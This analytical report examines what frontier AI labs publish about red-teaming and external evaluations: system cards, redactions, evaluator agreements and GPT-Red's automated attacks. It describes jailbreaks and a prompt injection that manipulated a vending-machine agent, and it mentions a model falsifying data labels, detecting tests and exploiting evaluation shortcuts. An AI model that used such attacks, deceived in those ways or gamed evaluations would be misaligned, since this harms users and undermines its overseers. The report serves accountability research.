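# What frontier AI labs disclose from red-team reports, and whether their promises of transparency can be checked

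## How a red-team exercise becomes a public document

In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that evaluate AI safety, reported on a pilot review of a monitoring system inside OpenAI. The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that OpenAI received a full 61-page internal report and the public received a broad summary.

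Red-teaming means testing an AI model or its safeguards by deliberately trying to make them fail. Safeguards are the filters, monitors and blocking systems that a developer puts around a model or product. The practice came to AI from cybersecurity, where, according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), red teams simulate break-ins to find flaws in digital defences. In AI, red teams often search for inputs that induce bad behaviour (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The best-known kind is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards and makes the system produce harmful content, such as instructions for building a weapon.

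A benchmark tests every model on the same fixed questions and counts the right answers, so two laboratories that run it the same way should get about the same score. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarks by describing it as dynamic and adversarial. The tester reads the model's answer, changes the approach and tries again. The result is a list of failures that particular testers found in the time they had. If they find none, that is fairly weak evidence of safety, because a more skilled or more patient attacker might have succeeded.

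The wording of red-teaming instructions can affect the results. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, took five real sets of instructions, including ones from Anthropic and Meta, and rewrote them to name different harms at different levels of detail. They gave the 45 versions to the same automated attacker and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Several properties of the instructions significantly predicted how often the attacks succeeded. Attacks tended to succeed more often when the instructions gave examples of harm, and less often when they defined harm explicitly. Language models carried out the attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is among human testers. Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, and found that some published reports mentioned red-teaming without describing the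 instructions. They call results without instructions "uninterpretable". That seems right for success rates and for any claim that the testers found nothing, but it goes a bit far for a successful jailbreak, which shows a weakness whatever the instructions were.

A developer's own staff do some of the red-teaming, and developers also bring in individuals from outside. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red-teamers who together spoke 45 languages, according to the company's submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Occasionally anyone may join, as in the contest with a $500,000 prize pool that Weedon (2025) describes in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*. An outside evaluator is an organisation separate from the developer, such as METR or Apollo Research, that tests the developer's models or reviews its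 safety claims. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for their governments, and both work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that internal teams know their systems deeply, while outsiders offer specialised expertise, a fresh perspective and independent methods. But an outside evaluator that chooses its own attacks may still need the developer's permission to publish the results.

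### From the transcript to the system card

In an invented example, a developer is about to release a chatbot with a filter meant to block requests for help with breaking into computers. It gives an outside evaluator two weeks with an unreleased version. On the sixth day, a tester finds a phrasing that gets past the filter. She tries it 50 times and it works 31 times. After the developer adjusts the filter, she tries it another 50 times and it works 9 times.

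At this point the finding exists only as raw transcripts and logs, which record every prompt, every answer, and the exact version of the model and the filter. The developer usually holds them because the model runs on its machines, and the evaluator may have a copy. But OpenAI offers some testers "zero-data retention", under which the company does not keep their queries, and researchers from METR and Redwood worked on OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises. There is little legitimate reason to edit a log, but someone can delete one or fail to make it. The logs also don't record why the tester tried a particular phrasing, or what she settled with the developer's engineers in conversation.

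Raw records matter because they let others reassess a result. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR first estimated that the company's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a human roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours, a correction that a reader could not have made from the first figure alone.

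The evaluator next writes the internal report, a full account of the exercise that goes to the developer but not to the public. The evaluator's staff control the text, but they have to condense two weeks of conversations into perhaps a dozen findings, each with a few sample exchanges and a judgement of how serious it is. They leave out most failed attempts, which removes much of the evidence about how hard the successful attack was to find. In the invented case, the report still contains the phrasing, both success rates and a warning that the repair is partial. If the developer's own staff did the testing, the developer writes this report too, and it may never have an outside reader.

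Then the developer reviews whatever the evaluator wants to publish. Outside assessors of OpenAI's models sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The contract excerpts attached to that post require written approval. They also class the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, and define unreleased models to include "versions and snapshots". So the tester's transcripts, which came from a pre-release version, could stay confidential even after the finished chatbot is on sale. Review can improve a report, for example when an engineer corrects the evaluator's misunderstanding of how the filter works. But an evaluator who needs approval may also soften a sentence before submitting the report, and readers of the published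 version can't tell that this happened.

Redaction is the removal of passages from a report before a wider audience sees it. In the invented case, the editor rightly cuts the phrasing first, because printing it would let anyone use the attack. The editor may then cut the description of the filter as a trade secret, and perhaps the success rates, which would show an attacker how many tries to expect. Only the developer and the evaluator can compare the full report with the redacted one, since everyone else has at most the redacted version. Readers can see how many cuts there are and roughly how long they are if black bars mark them, but if the editor closes the gaps, they can't tell that anything was removed.

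An evaluator can partly make up for redactions with a redaction statement, a public statement of whether the cuts removed anything important to its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* includes one near the top that covers all four participating companies. (A risk report is a periodic argument, by a developer or an evaluator, about how much risk a company's systems pose, as distinct from a report on one model release.) Meta-transparency is the evaluator's broader right to tell the public what conditions and limits it worked under, including how redactions affect its conclusions.

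METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions in their October summary. The terms for Apollo Research's work at OpenAI, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allow Apollo to explain how redactions affect its conclusions. They require Apollo to get an attestation before it publishes anything it learned from talking to employees, unless it can establish the point independently. An attestation is a formal statement by the developer that a fact is true, which the evaluator may then cite.

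The last document is the one the public reads. It may be the evaluator's own summary, but often it is a passage in the system card (also called a "model card" or "model report"), the developer's public report on a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards, usually issued at release. The developer writes the system card and can change any sentence in it. The invented finding might appear there as "External testers identified a weakness in our cyber safeguards, which we have since addressed." This is true if "addressed" can mean "reduced", but it omits the 31 and the 9, the two weeks of access, and the warning about the partial repair.

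Real summaries can be about as thin. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes private red-team campaigns that yield only "terse system card summaries with limited methodological detail". In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant.

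### Four things a lab can disclose

A lab can disclose that a test took place, how the testers did it, what they found, or what the lab did in response, and withhold the rest. The invented sentence about cyber safeguards reveals that there was a test but includes nothing about the method. Its only result is "a weakness" of unknown size, and it describes the response in one word.

The fact that a test took place is the easiest thing to disclose and the least informative, although readers who know about a test can at least ask about it. The method includes who attacked, which version they attacked, which safeguards were switched on, and how much time and computing power the attackers had. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports contain most of this, subject to security and confidentiality, and has a good example of why. When UK AISI raised the budget in a test of hacking skill from 10 million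 to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still improving at the highest budget tried. Without knowing the budget behind a score, readers can't tell whether the model had reached its limit. Developers do not reliably supply such details even for benchmarks, which are easier to describe. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined three reports and found that none gave full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities.

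Labs can publish specific, unflattering results when they want to. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) discloses that CAISI's team found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and that the attack the team built from them worked about half the time.

The lab's response is the hardest of the four to determine. Weedon asks how red-team findings enter into decisions, and a published finding may not include the answer. A lab might respond by repairing a filter, delaying a launch or accepting the risk, and "addressed" could describe at least two of these. Outside evaluators may be no more able than the public to determine what the lab did. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, and that the two organisations said they had not verified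 the fixes.

### Completeness and checkability

People who argue about transparency can easily confuse whether a disclosure is complete with whether an outsider could tell if it were not.

A disclosure should count as complete if it leaves out nothing that would change a careful reader's conclusion. Labs can meet this standard without publishing two weeks of transcripts, which readers don't need and some of which would be dangerous to print. The invented system card fails the standard because it omits that the attack still worked 9 times in 50, and a reader who knew this would understand the word "addressed" differently.

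But if the repair had worked completely and the attack had succeeded 0 times in 50, the developer could have printed the same sentence, and it would have been a nearly complete account. Outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart. This is bad for the public and also for a candid developer, which cannot show that it has held nothing back.

Readers can see that a report full of black bars is incomplete. With a redaction statement, they still cannot see what the developer removed, but they have the word of an evaluator who saw it. How much they can rely on that depends on how free the evaluator was to write the statement and whether the evaluator saw everything.

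Whether outsiders can check an attack also depends on what the testers attacked. If a lab publishes an attack on a released chatbot, anyone with an account can try it, though perhaps against a newer filter than the one the testers faced. Outsiders can't try an attack on an unreleased version or on a monitoring system that runs only within the company. They have to rely on the company and on the few people it let in, who may publish only what their agreements allow.

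## What labs publish about red-teaming in their own system cards

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and classed it as its first model at the Critical level of cyber capability. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and develop attacks on well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Labs have the strongest reason to publish a lot about their red-teaming when a model is this capable.

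OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more than 70 figures, and much of it is specific. But OpenAI describes the part on safeguards as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which contains further details, including some that could help attackers. OpenAI's leadership used the internal report when deciding that the safeguards were good enough for a public launch, so outsiders have less information for evaluating that decision than the leadership had.

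### Four firms and no qualifying jailbreak

Four private red-teaming firms tried to jailbreak Astra, and OpenAI reports that none found a jailbreak that met its criteria. The firms used both human testers and automated methods, and they worked through a testing interface that showed which layer of the safeguards had blocked a request, which ordinary customers can't see. OpenAI asked the firms for records of their attacks so that its engineers could reproduce and fix whatever the firms found.

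OpenAI first measures how much help prohibited by its policies a jailbreak unlocks ("coverage gain"). If the jailbreak unlocks any, OpenAI then measures whether it has made the model less capable ("capability degradation"), presumably because a jailbroken model that can't write working code is of little use to an attacker. For jailbreaks aimed at cyberattacks, OpenAI uses ExploitBench, a benchmark built on 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. It screens each jailbreak on a small part of the benchmark before running the full benchmark.

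This is a sensible definition of success, but OpenAI gives no thresholds for it. "No jailbreaks that met these criteria" might mean that every attack failed, or that the firms found a dozen narrow jailbreaks that didn't meet the criteria. OpenAI tracked findings and repairs throughout the exercise, so it probably knows which is true, but it doesn't publish a count.

OpenAI also doesn't name the firms or give the number of testers, hours or attempts. The card's wording would be the same whether each of the four firms had assigned one person for a week or ten people for two months, though the smaller effort would justify much less confidence.

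OpenAI also doesn't specify which configuration of the safeguards the firms faced, which matters because Astra's behavior varies greatly between configurations. Vetted security professionals can apply for a setting called Daybreak Blue, which permits more defensive work. Astra completed 92% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (code that demonstrates that an attacker could use a flaw) with this setting, compared with 2.4% without it. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a stricter setting than the ordinary one. If the firms failed to break the ordinary configuration, that would be weak evidence that the permissive one is secure.

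OpenAI's own automated red-teaming had more mixed results. The company replayed old jailbreaks, varied them systematically and searched for new kinds. It reports "no material regressions" on the old ones, and the variations produced no successful exploits on the benchmark. The search for new kinds did find jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development. OpenAI says it put mitigations in place and is still testing them. It doesn't disclose how many of these jailbreaks it found, how often they worked, or how often they still work. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these results alongside the passage about the four firms, which would give too favorable a picture by itself.

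Part of the automated work took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours in Nvidia A100 equivalents, or about 23 years of computing on a single chip. The estimate covers only the model under attack, not the attacking models, so the real total is higher. Readers can't calculate the number of attempts from this figure, because the same computing could run a moderate number of long conversations or an enormous number of short ones.

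### Refusal rates and attack rates

Other jailbreak results in the card are easier to use. OpenAI used attacker models to write a fixed set of adversarial prompts, then counted how often each of its own models refused to help. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59.0% (53.9% to 64.1%). On the most severe biological prompts, Astra refused 98.2% and Sol 10.3%. OpenAI ran these tests without the production safeguards, so the figures describe the model alone. Half of the prompts in each test came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise one attacker's style.

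OpenAI explains in the card that the comparison with Sol favors Astra. The company had instructed the attackers to beat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly on the resulting prompts. In a separate post on the path to Astra's release, OpenAI gives the 91.5% and the 59% in one sentence, without the intervals or this explanation. Both numbers are accurate, but a reader of the post could easily mistake the gap for a measure of progress against ordinary attacks.

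OpenAI uses a stricter measure for attackers who adapt their approach over several turns of conversation. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. This is closer to what a defender cares about, since real attackers don't stop after the first refusal, and it makes the number of attempts part of the result.

The card's most fully described attack result comes from Gray Swan, a company that develops automated red-teaming tools. Gray Swan tested indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for. The card says Gray Swan ran 1,810 selected attacks against a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

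The table compares what OpenAI disclosed about three of these tests.

| | Four firms' jailbreak test | Fixed jailbreak prompts | Gray Swan's prompt injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | Four unnamed firms; number of people not given | Attacker models | Gray Swan; number of people not given |
| Hours | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Attempts | Not given | Number of prompts not given with the results | 1,810 attacks; rates for up to 15 attempts per scenario |
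| What counts as success | Coverage gain, then capability degradation; no thresholds | The model fails to refuse unsafe help | The attack redirects the agent to a harmful action |
| Model version | Astra, exact version not given | Astra, exact version not given | A checkpoint with safeguards enabled |
| Safeguards | On; configuration not given | Production safeguards off | On |
| Examples of attacks | None | None | None |
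| Comparison | None | Earlier OpenAI models | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Human baseline | None | None | None |
| Fixes | A general process for rapid repairs | Robustness training, described in general terms | None tied to these results |

The result that sounds most reassuring, from the four firms, has the fewest details behind it.

OpenAI discloses much more about what Astra can do than about how hard its safeguards are to break. One biology test has 322 questions on laboratory problems in virology, written and reviewed by PhD-level experts in the field. A model gets credit for a question only if it picks every correct statement and no wrong one. OpenAI publishes the average score of 36 human experts (22.1%), the threshold it derived from their scores (31%), and Astra's score (55.78%, or 63.11% if refusals count as successes). Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra's hacking skill and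 reported that it solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for Sol. OpenAI's disclosures about capabilities and safeguards differ partly because a benchmark has a fixed number of questions to score against, while red-teamers have to keep a record of their own effort.

But some outside evaluators did supply such a record, even for open-ended work. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage, with high-throughput access for two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo added that such low rates are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the model often showed signs of detecting that it was being tested and because testing time was short. Readers can use the length of access and Apollo's own opinion of the result to decide how much weight to give it, but the four firms' finding came with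 no comparable information.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested Astra's biological safeguards. The safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. Publishing both figures is good practice because a developer can raise the refusal rate by making the model refuse more of everything. The system card omits the number of requests. The refusals include "soft" ones, where a panel of models judged that the answer didn't really help.

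OpenAI sometimes says when it is withholding information. It says it is not naming the products in which Astra found previously unknown flaws while their makers fix them, and that it is leaving out detailed biological attack scenarios, which it shared with selected third parties. The passages on jailbreak red-teaming have no such notices, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI left out the number of testers deliberately or didn't think to include it.

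The card also has a change log. On 9 September OpenAI removed a comparison plot that it considered confusing, and on 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding a misconfiguration. The log is useful because the company can edit the web page at any time, and it lets readers notice that a published result has changed. They still need a saved copy to see exactly what the old version contained.

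### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's summary of its cyber results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, mostly compares them with its other models. Anthropic reports that the two have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it has released, and that Mythos 5.1 "substantially outperforms" Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card. The summary names four of these tests, ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. OpenAI also uses ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which helps readers compare the labs, though two labs can run the same benchmark with different tools and budgets. The tests measure what the models can do for an attacker, but not how many hours an attacker would need to get past the safeguards or whether the safeguards would hold.

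The same card links to a separate August 2026 risk report whose file name includes "Redacted", so readers know from the start that some of the report is missing.

Anthropic also bases some conclusions on earlier documents. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company argues that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and shows no new concerning alignment properties. The argument is reasonable if Anthropic tested Fable 5 well and compared the two models fairly. To check it, a reader also needs the Fable 5 card, and any gap in that card carries over to the assessment of Opus 5.

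A system card's length is a poor guide to how much it contains about outside testing. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, counted the pages of an earlier Anthropic card for the July 2025 edition of its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The card covered an Opus and a Sonnet model. Of its 122 pages, 36 were about tests of severe risks and 2 were about external evaluations. Two pages could be enough to summarize one test well, but not to describe several in much detail.

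Google spreads its safety information over more documents. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, says that its safety reports contain the full results of its frontier evaluations and that its model cards summarise them. One such report, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), accompanied a model released that November. The framework behind it covers four areas of severe risk: weapons-related information, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. It also includes an exploratory approach to misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

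System cards can contain little about red-teaming. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* card, from February 2026, notes that its safety results come from automated evaluations, not human evaluation or red-teaming. It also gives each score only as a change from another model. A drop in forbidden content from 60% of test cases to 58% would therefore appear as the same two-point improvement as a drop from 4% to 2%, though a model at 58% still fails most of the time. Google refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the method behind the scores.

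Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, from August 2026, also refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on its limitations. In the earlier card, Google writes that it is continually working to improve resistance to jailbreaks and has "recently strengthened the mitigations". Google doesn't disclose the finding that prompted this change, so a reader can't judge whether it was a small adjustment or a fix for a serious problem.

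Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists all the company's cards, with one date for each under the heading "Published or updated". The card for Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new frontier model, is marked "Updated 13 October 2026". That date doesn't show when Google first published the card or what it changed that day, whereas OpenAI's change log for Astra at least describes each revision.

### GPT-Red and the 84%

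A lab can publish an exact figure and still give outsiders almost nothing to examine. In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models. GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again, much as a human red-teamer would. OpenAI trained it by self-play, rewarding it for every valid failure it caused in a group of defending models, and rewarding the defenders for resisting and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders got better, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

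According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the GPT-Red model succeeded in 84% of the scenarios in a prompt-injection test, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Both attacked GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model. The scenarios came from an internal copy of a test arena that Dziemian and colleagues described in 2025, and they differed from the ones GPT-Red had trained on.

OpenAI doesn't say in its account of the test how many scenarios it used, so the two percentages could be, for example, 32 and 5 out of 38 or 420 and 65 out of 500. It also doesn't say how many human testers there were, how skilled they were, how long they worked, or how many attempts each side had.

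The missing attempt counts are probably the biggest problem. The rate counts scenarios in which an attack succeeded, so more tries should mean a higher score. A program can make thousands of attempts while a person makes ten. If that happened here, some of the gap between 84% and 13% comes from the number of attempts rather than skill. The result would still matter, since real attackers can automate their work too, but it would support a different claim about GPT-Red's skill.

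Outsiders can't rerun the comparison because OpenAI keeps both GPT-Red and the copy of the arena internal. It has good reason to withhold GPT-Red, which it deliberately trained in malicious skills. The company publishes one sample conversation, in which GPT-5.1 follows a planted instruction and GPT-5.6 ignores it. The sample shows what a success looks like, but readers can't tell whether it is typical, because OpenAI chose it.

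The same page also reports that 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, or 1 in 2,000, worked against GPT-5.6 Sol. This rate can't be compared directly with the 84%, because it counts single attempts and the 84% counts whole scenarios. OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It measured the 0.05% in environments held out from training, which makes the figure more credible, but the attacker was still the one used in training.

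The most informative result on the page, reported without a percentage, is GPT-Red's attack on an AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI set GPT-Red three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three against the live machine. OpenAI says that it disclosed the weaknesses and that new safeguards are being tested. The account gives the target, the criteria for success, the outcome and the response, but not the number of attempts.

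GPT-Red also appears in the Astra card, where OpenAI names it as one of the attacker models that wrote the fixed jailbreak prompts. The 91.5% refusal rate therefore depends on attacks from a tool that no outsider can run.

### Why studies of disclosure disagree

Two studies in December 2025 rated xAI, the developer of the Grok models, very differently. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave it 14 out of 100, tied with Midjourney for last place. *AI Transparency Atlas* gave it about 80%, placing it among the leaders with Microsoft and Anthropic.

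The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates how open a company is about its main model, including where the training data came from, how much computing the training used, and what happens once people are using the product. Safety testing is only one part of the score, so a company could describe every red-team exercise in full and still score low if it disclosed little about its data, and a high score is only weak evidence that a company reports its red-teaming well. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and IBM came top with 95.

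The Atlas lists 23 subsections that good documentation should have and gives safety evaluation 25% of the weight and critical risks another 20%. Language models collected the public documentation for 50 models and scored how complete it was for less than $3 in total, which is cheap enough to repeat every week. But a method that rewards the presence of a topic will tend to give too high a score to a card that mentions red-teaming without details. The four-firm result in the Astra card would probably score well, since it has its own heading and the card describes the method and states the result.

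STREAM, the standard used in the October 2025 comparison by Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, is much more demanding. It was written for benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its criteria include how the test relates to a real threat, how the graders scored the answers, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how humans did on the same questions. Detail counts as disclosure only if it helps an outsider judge whether the test was rigorous. All three reports in the comparison fell short of the standard, but three reports on one kind of risk are too few to draw conclusions about the industry. STREAM also has no criteria for open-ended jailbreak exercises, where the number of testers and their hours would matter most.

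The entries in the November 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* fall between a checklist and a judgement. They record whether a developer describes the test environment and how testers drew out the model's abilities, includes benchmarks and baselines, and gives numbers. An entry on Google's cyber thresholds, for example, lists three sets of hacking challenges, from undergraduate to professional level, and notes that the model had set off an early warning without reaching the threshold. The entries are more informative than a single score but harder to combine across companies.

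*The 2025 AI Agent Index* counts products instead of companies or system cards. It draws on public information and correspondence with developers to cover 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Some of these agents run on models that have long system cards, so a developer can look more open in a study of models than in a study of agents. The stricter count seems right for readers who care about safeguards, because an agent with access to a browser or a bank account can fail in ways that a test of the model alone would miss.

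SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, counted 857 releases by Chinese developers and found that 31 of them, or 3.6%, had a safety result for that specific model. The developer had published the result by launch for only 9. A single number was enough to count as a result. The share depends on what counts as a release. A developer that puts out ten sizes of one model and publishes a safety result only for the largest would score one in ten. SemiAnalysis gives no comparable figure for American developers, so its count can't establish that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones, even if the Astra card makes that seem likely.

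None of these studies tested whether the published results are true. A developer could invent a refusal rate, add a sample size and a confidence interval, and score higher than one that honestly reported a jailbreak without counting the attempts.

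## What outside evaluators may publish, and who decides on redactions

An outside evaluator that has worked inside a lab may know whether a system card's results are accurate and whether the lab left out something important. The public learns this only if the evaluator's agreement with the developer allows it to publish, and outsiders rarely see these agreements in full. Much of the public evidence about them comes from METR, which has worked with developers since 2023 and often describes its terms alongside its results.

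The agreement has to settle whether the developer reads the draft before publication, what it may cut, and who decides on disputed cuts. It also has to settle whether the evaluator may tell readers about the cuts, and whether it may say publicly that the developer is wrong.

### What the terms prevent and permit

A company's right to review a report before publication may or may not include the right to block it. METR sent a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report* to the four participating companies a week before it planned to publish in May 2026. METR says it did so to notify them, not to seek their approval, and that it made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

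Anthropic had much more power over METR's review of one section of the company's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. They also say that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that METR kept all its conclusions and made only minor changes, mostly to the wording. The veto therefore had little visible effect in this case. But if Anthropic had used it, the disclosure would have gone unpublished too, and readers might never have known that METR had written a review.

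The grounds for redaction determine how much a reader can guess about a missing passage. If a developer may cut only details that would help an attacker, the reader knows roughly what was removed. Anthropic had much broader grounds in an assessment of how much AI is speeding up its research. It could redact any non-public information, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so this covers almost all the evidence. It doesn't cover the evaluator's own judgement, and METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

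METR described a more limited freedom to publish after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It said it could freely publish the parts of its evaluation that relied only on information that was public by then. This prevents a developer from suppressing an analysis that anyone could have done. But evaluators are given private access to learn things that are not public, so the developer still controls the most valuable part of the work.

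Someone also has to decide whether a passage falls within the permitted grounds for redaction. If the developer decides, it can interpret even a narrow ground broadly, for example by calling an embarrassing passage a trade secret, and the evaluator can only object. Good-faith disputes are also fairly common. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, cites a person familiar with the labs' past dealings who says that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. An evaluator has more leverage if it can question a redaction in public, as Anthropic agreed in October 2026 that METR could do in its later embedded work.

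In the weakest form of meta-transparency about redactions, the evaluator may say only that the developer removed something. It is more useful to readers if the evaluator may also say whether the conclusions depended on the missing material, and more useful still if it may list what the developer removed.

A list of redactions need not reveal what was redacted. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed the cuts online. METR had removed details and specific wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that it had shared with OpenAI on 1 August. He said that none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. Researchers interested in the model's reasoning now know that longer extracts exist and can ask OpenAI for them.

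Describing a redaction can reveal the information it was meant to hide. If an evaluator wrote that a company had removed a chart of its next model's training progress, competitors would learn that the next model was already in training. In its work with Anthropic, METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing information that the company had asked it to withhold. So even when evaluators have a right to describe redactions, they and the company may disagree about how specific the description can be.

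An evaluator's right to publish disagreements keeps a developer from presenting a review as an endorsement. Without that right, a developer could truthfully announce that METR had reviewed its risk report, and METR could not say publicly that it found the report unconvincing.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. METR (2026), which had some private information, published a response in May saying it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would not have known about this objection.

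METR and Anthropic disagreed on a narrower point in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but said that these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, but the disagreement still became public.

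### Five engagements

The table compares five METR engagements from 2023 to 2026, two of them with Redwood. The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports share a row because METR did the same kind of work in each, though the terms may have differed.

| Engagement | What the evaluators saw | The developer's power over publication | What the evaluators could say about cuts | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
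| Pilots with GPT-4 and Claude (2023) | For GPT-4, several early versions but not the final one | METR had no right to disclose findings outside the labs | Nothing | For GPT-4, a passage in OpenAI's system card |
| Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports (October 2025 to October 2026) | Unredacted reports, and in some cases other private material | In the October 2026 review, a veto and the right to redact any part | METR discussed Anthropic's cuts to its own report, and said in October 2026 that there were none to the review | METR's reviews, including a disagreement |
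| *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) | Internal models and private information from four companies | Each company approved the use of its private information but not the report | METR noted cuts that it considered highly relevant | METR's own report |
| Hugging Face investigation (August 2026) | Evidence mostly from 7 to 13 July, over six days on site | OpenAI could redact | A redaction statement | A report by the investigators |
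| Exercise on OpenAI's monitoring (July to August 2026) | Code, monitor settings, documents and about a dozen staff members | OpenAI could redact whatever it considered confidential or sensitive | No independent right to describe the cuts | A short post |

METR did the 2023 pilots under the name ARC Evals, when it was part of the Alignment Research Center. Non-disclosure agreements covered all the work. METR has since said that it had neither the right nor the responsibility to disclose its findings outside the labs, and that nobody formally expected the work to inform deployment decisions. If METR had found something alarming in GPT-4, it would have depended on OpenAI to tell the public.

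OpenAI disclosed some important limits of the GPT-4 pilot in its system card. The evaluators could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks), and they never had the final version, which was more capable in some relevant ways. OpenAI said they would need to do both to judge certain risks reliably. This warning was fair, but OpenAI gave it voluntarily. METR later said that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude.

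When METR reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage risk report in October 2025, Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR could therefore compare them line by line, which no outside reader can do. Anthropic argued in the report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting autonomously in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and METR agreed with that conclusion.

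Anthropic again provided an unredacted text when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the version dated 11 February and then a later one, and published both reviews with an appendix on the differences between them. The later review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covers the version METR received on 3 March. It summarizes the redactions for the public version and gives METR's opinion that Anthropic generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. Publishing both reviews was a good decision because readers can see what changed between them, rather than having to trust that nothing important disappeared.

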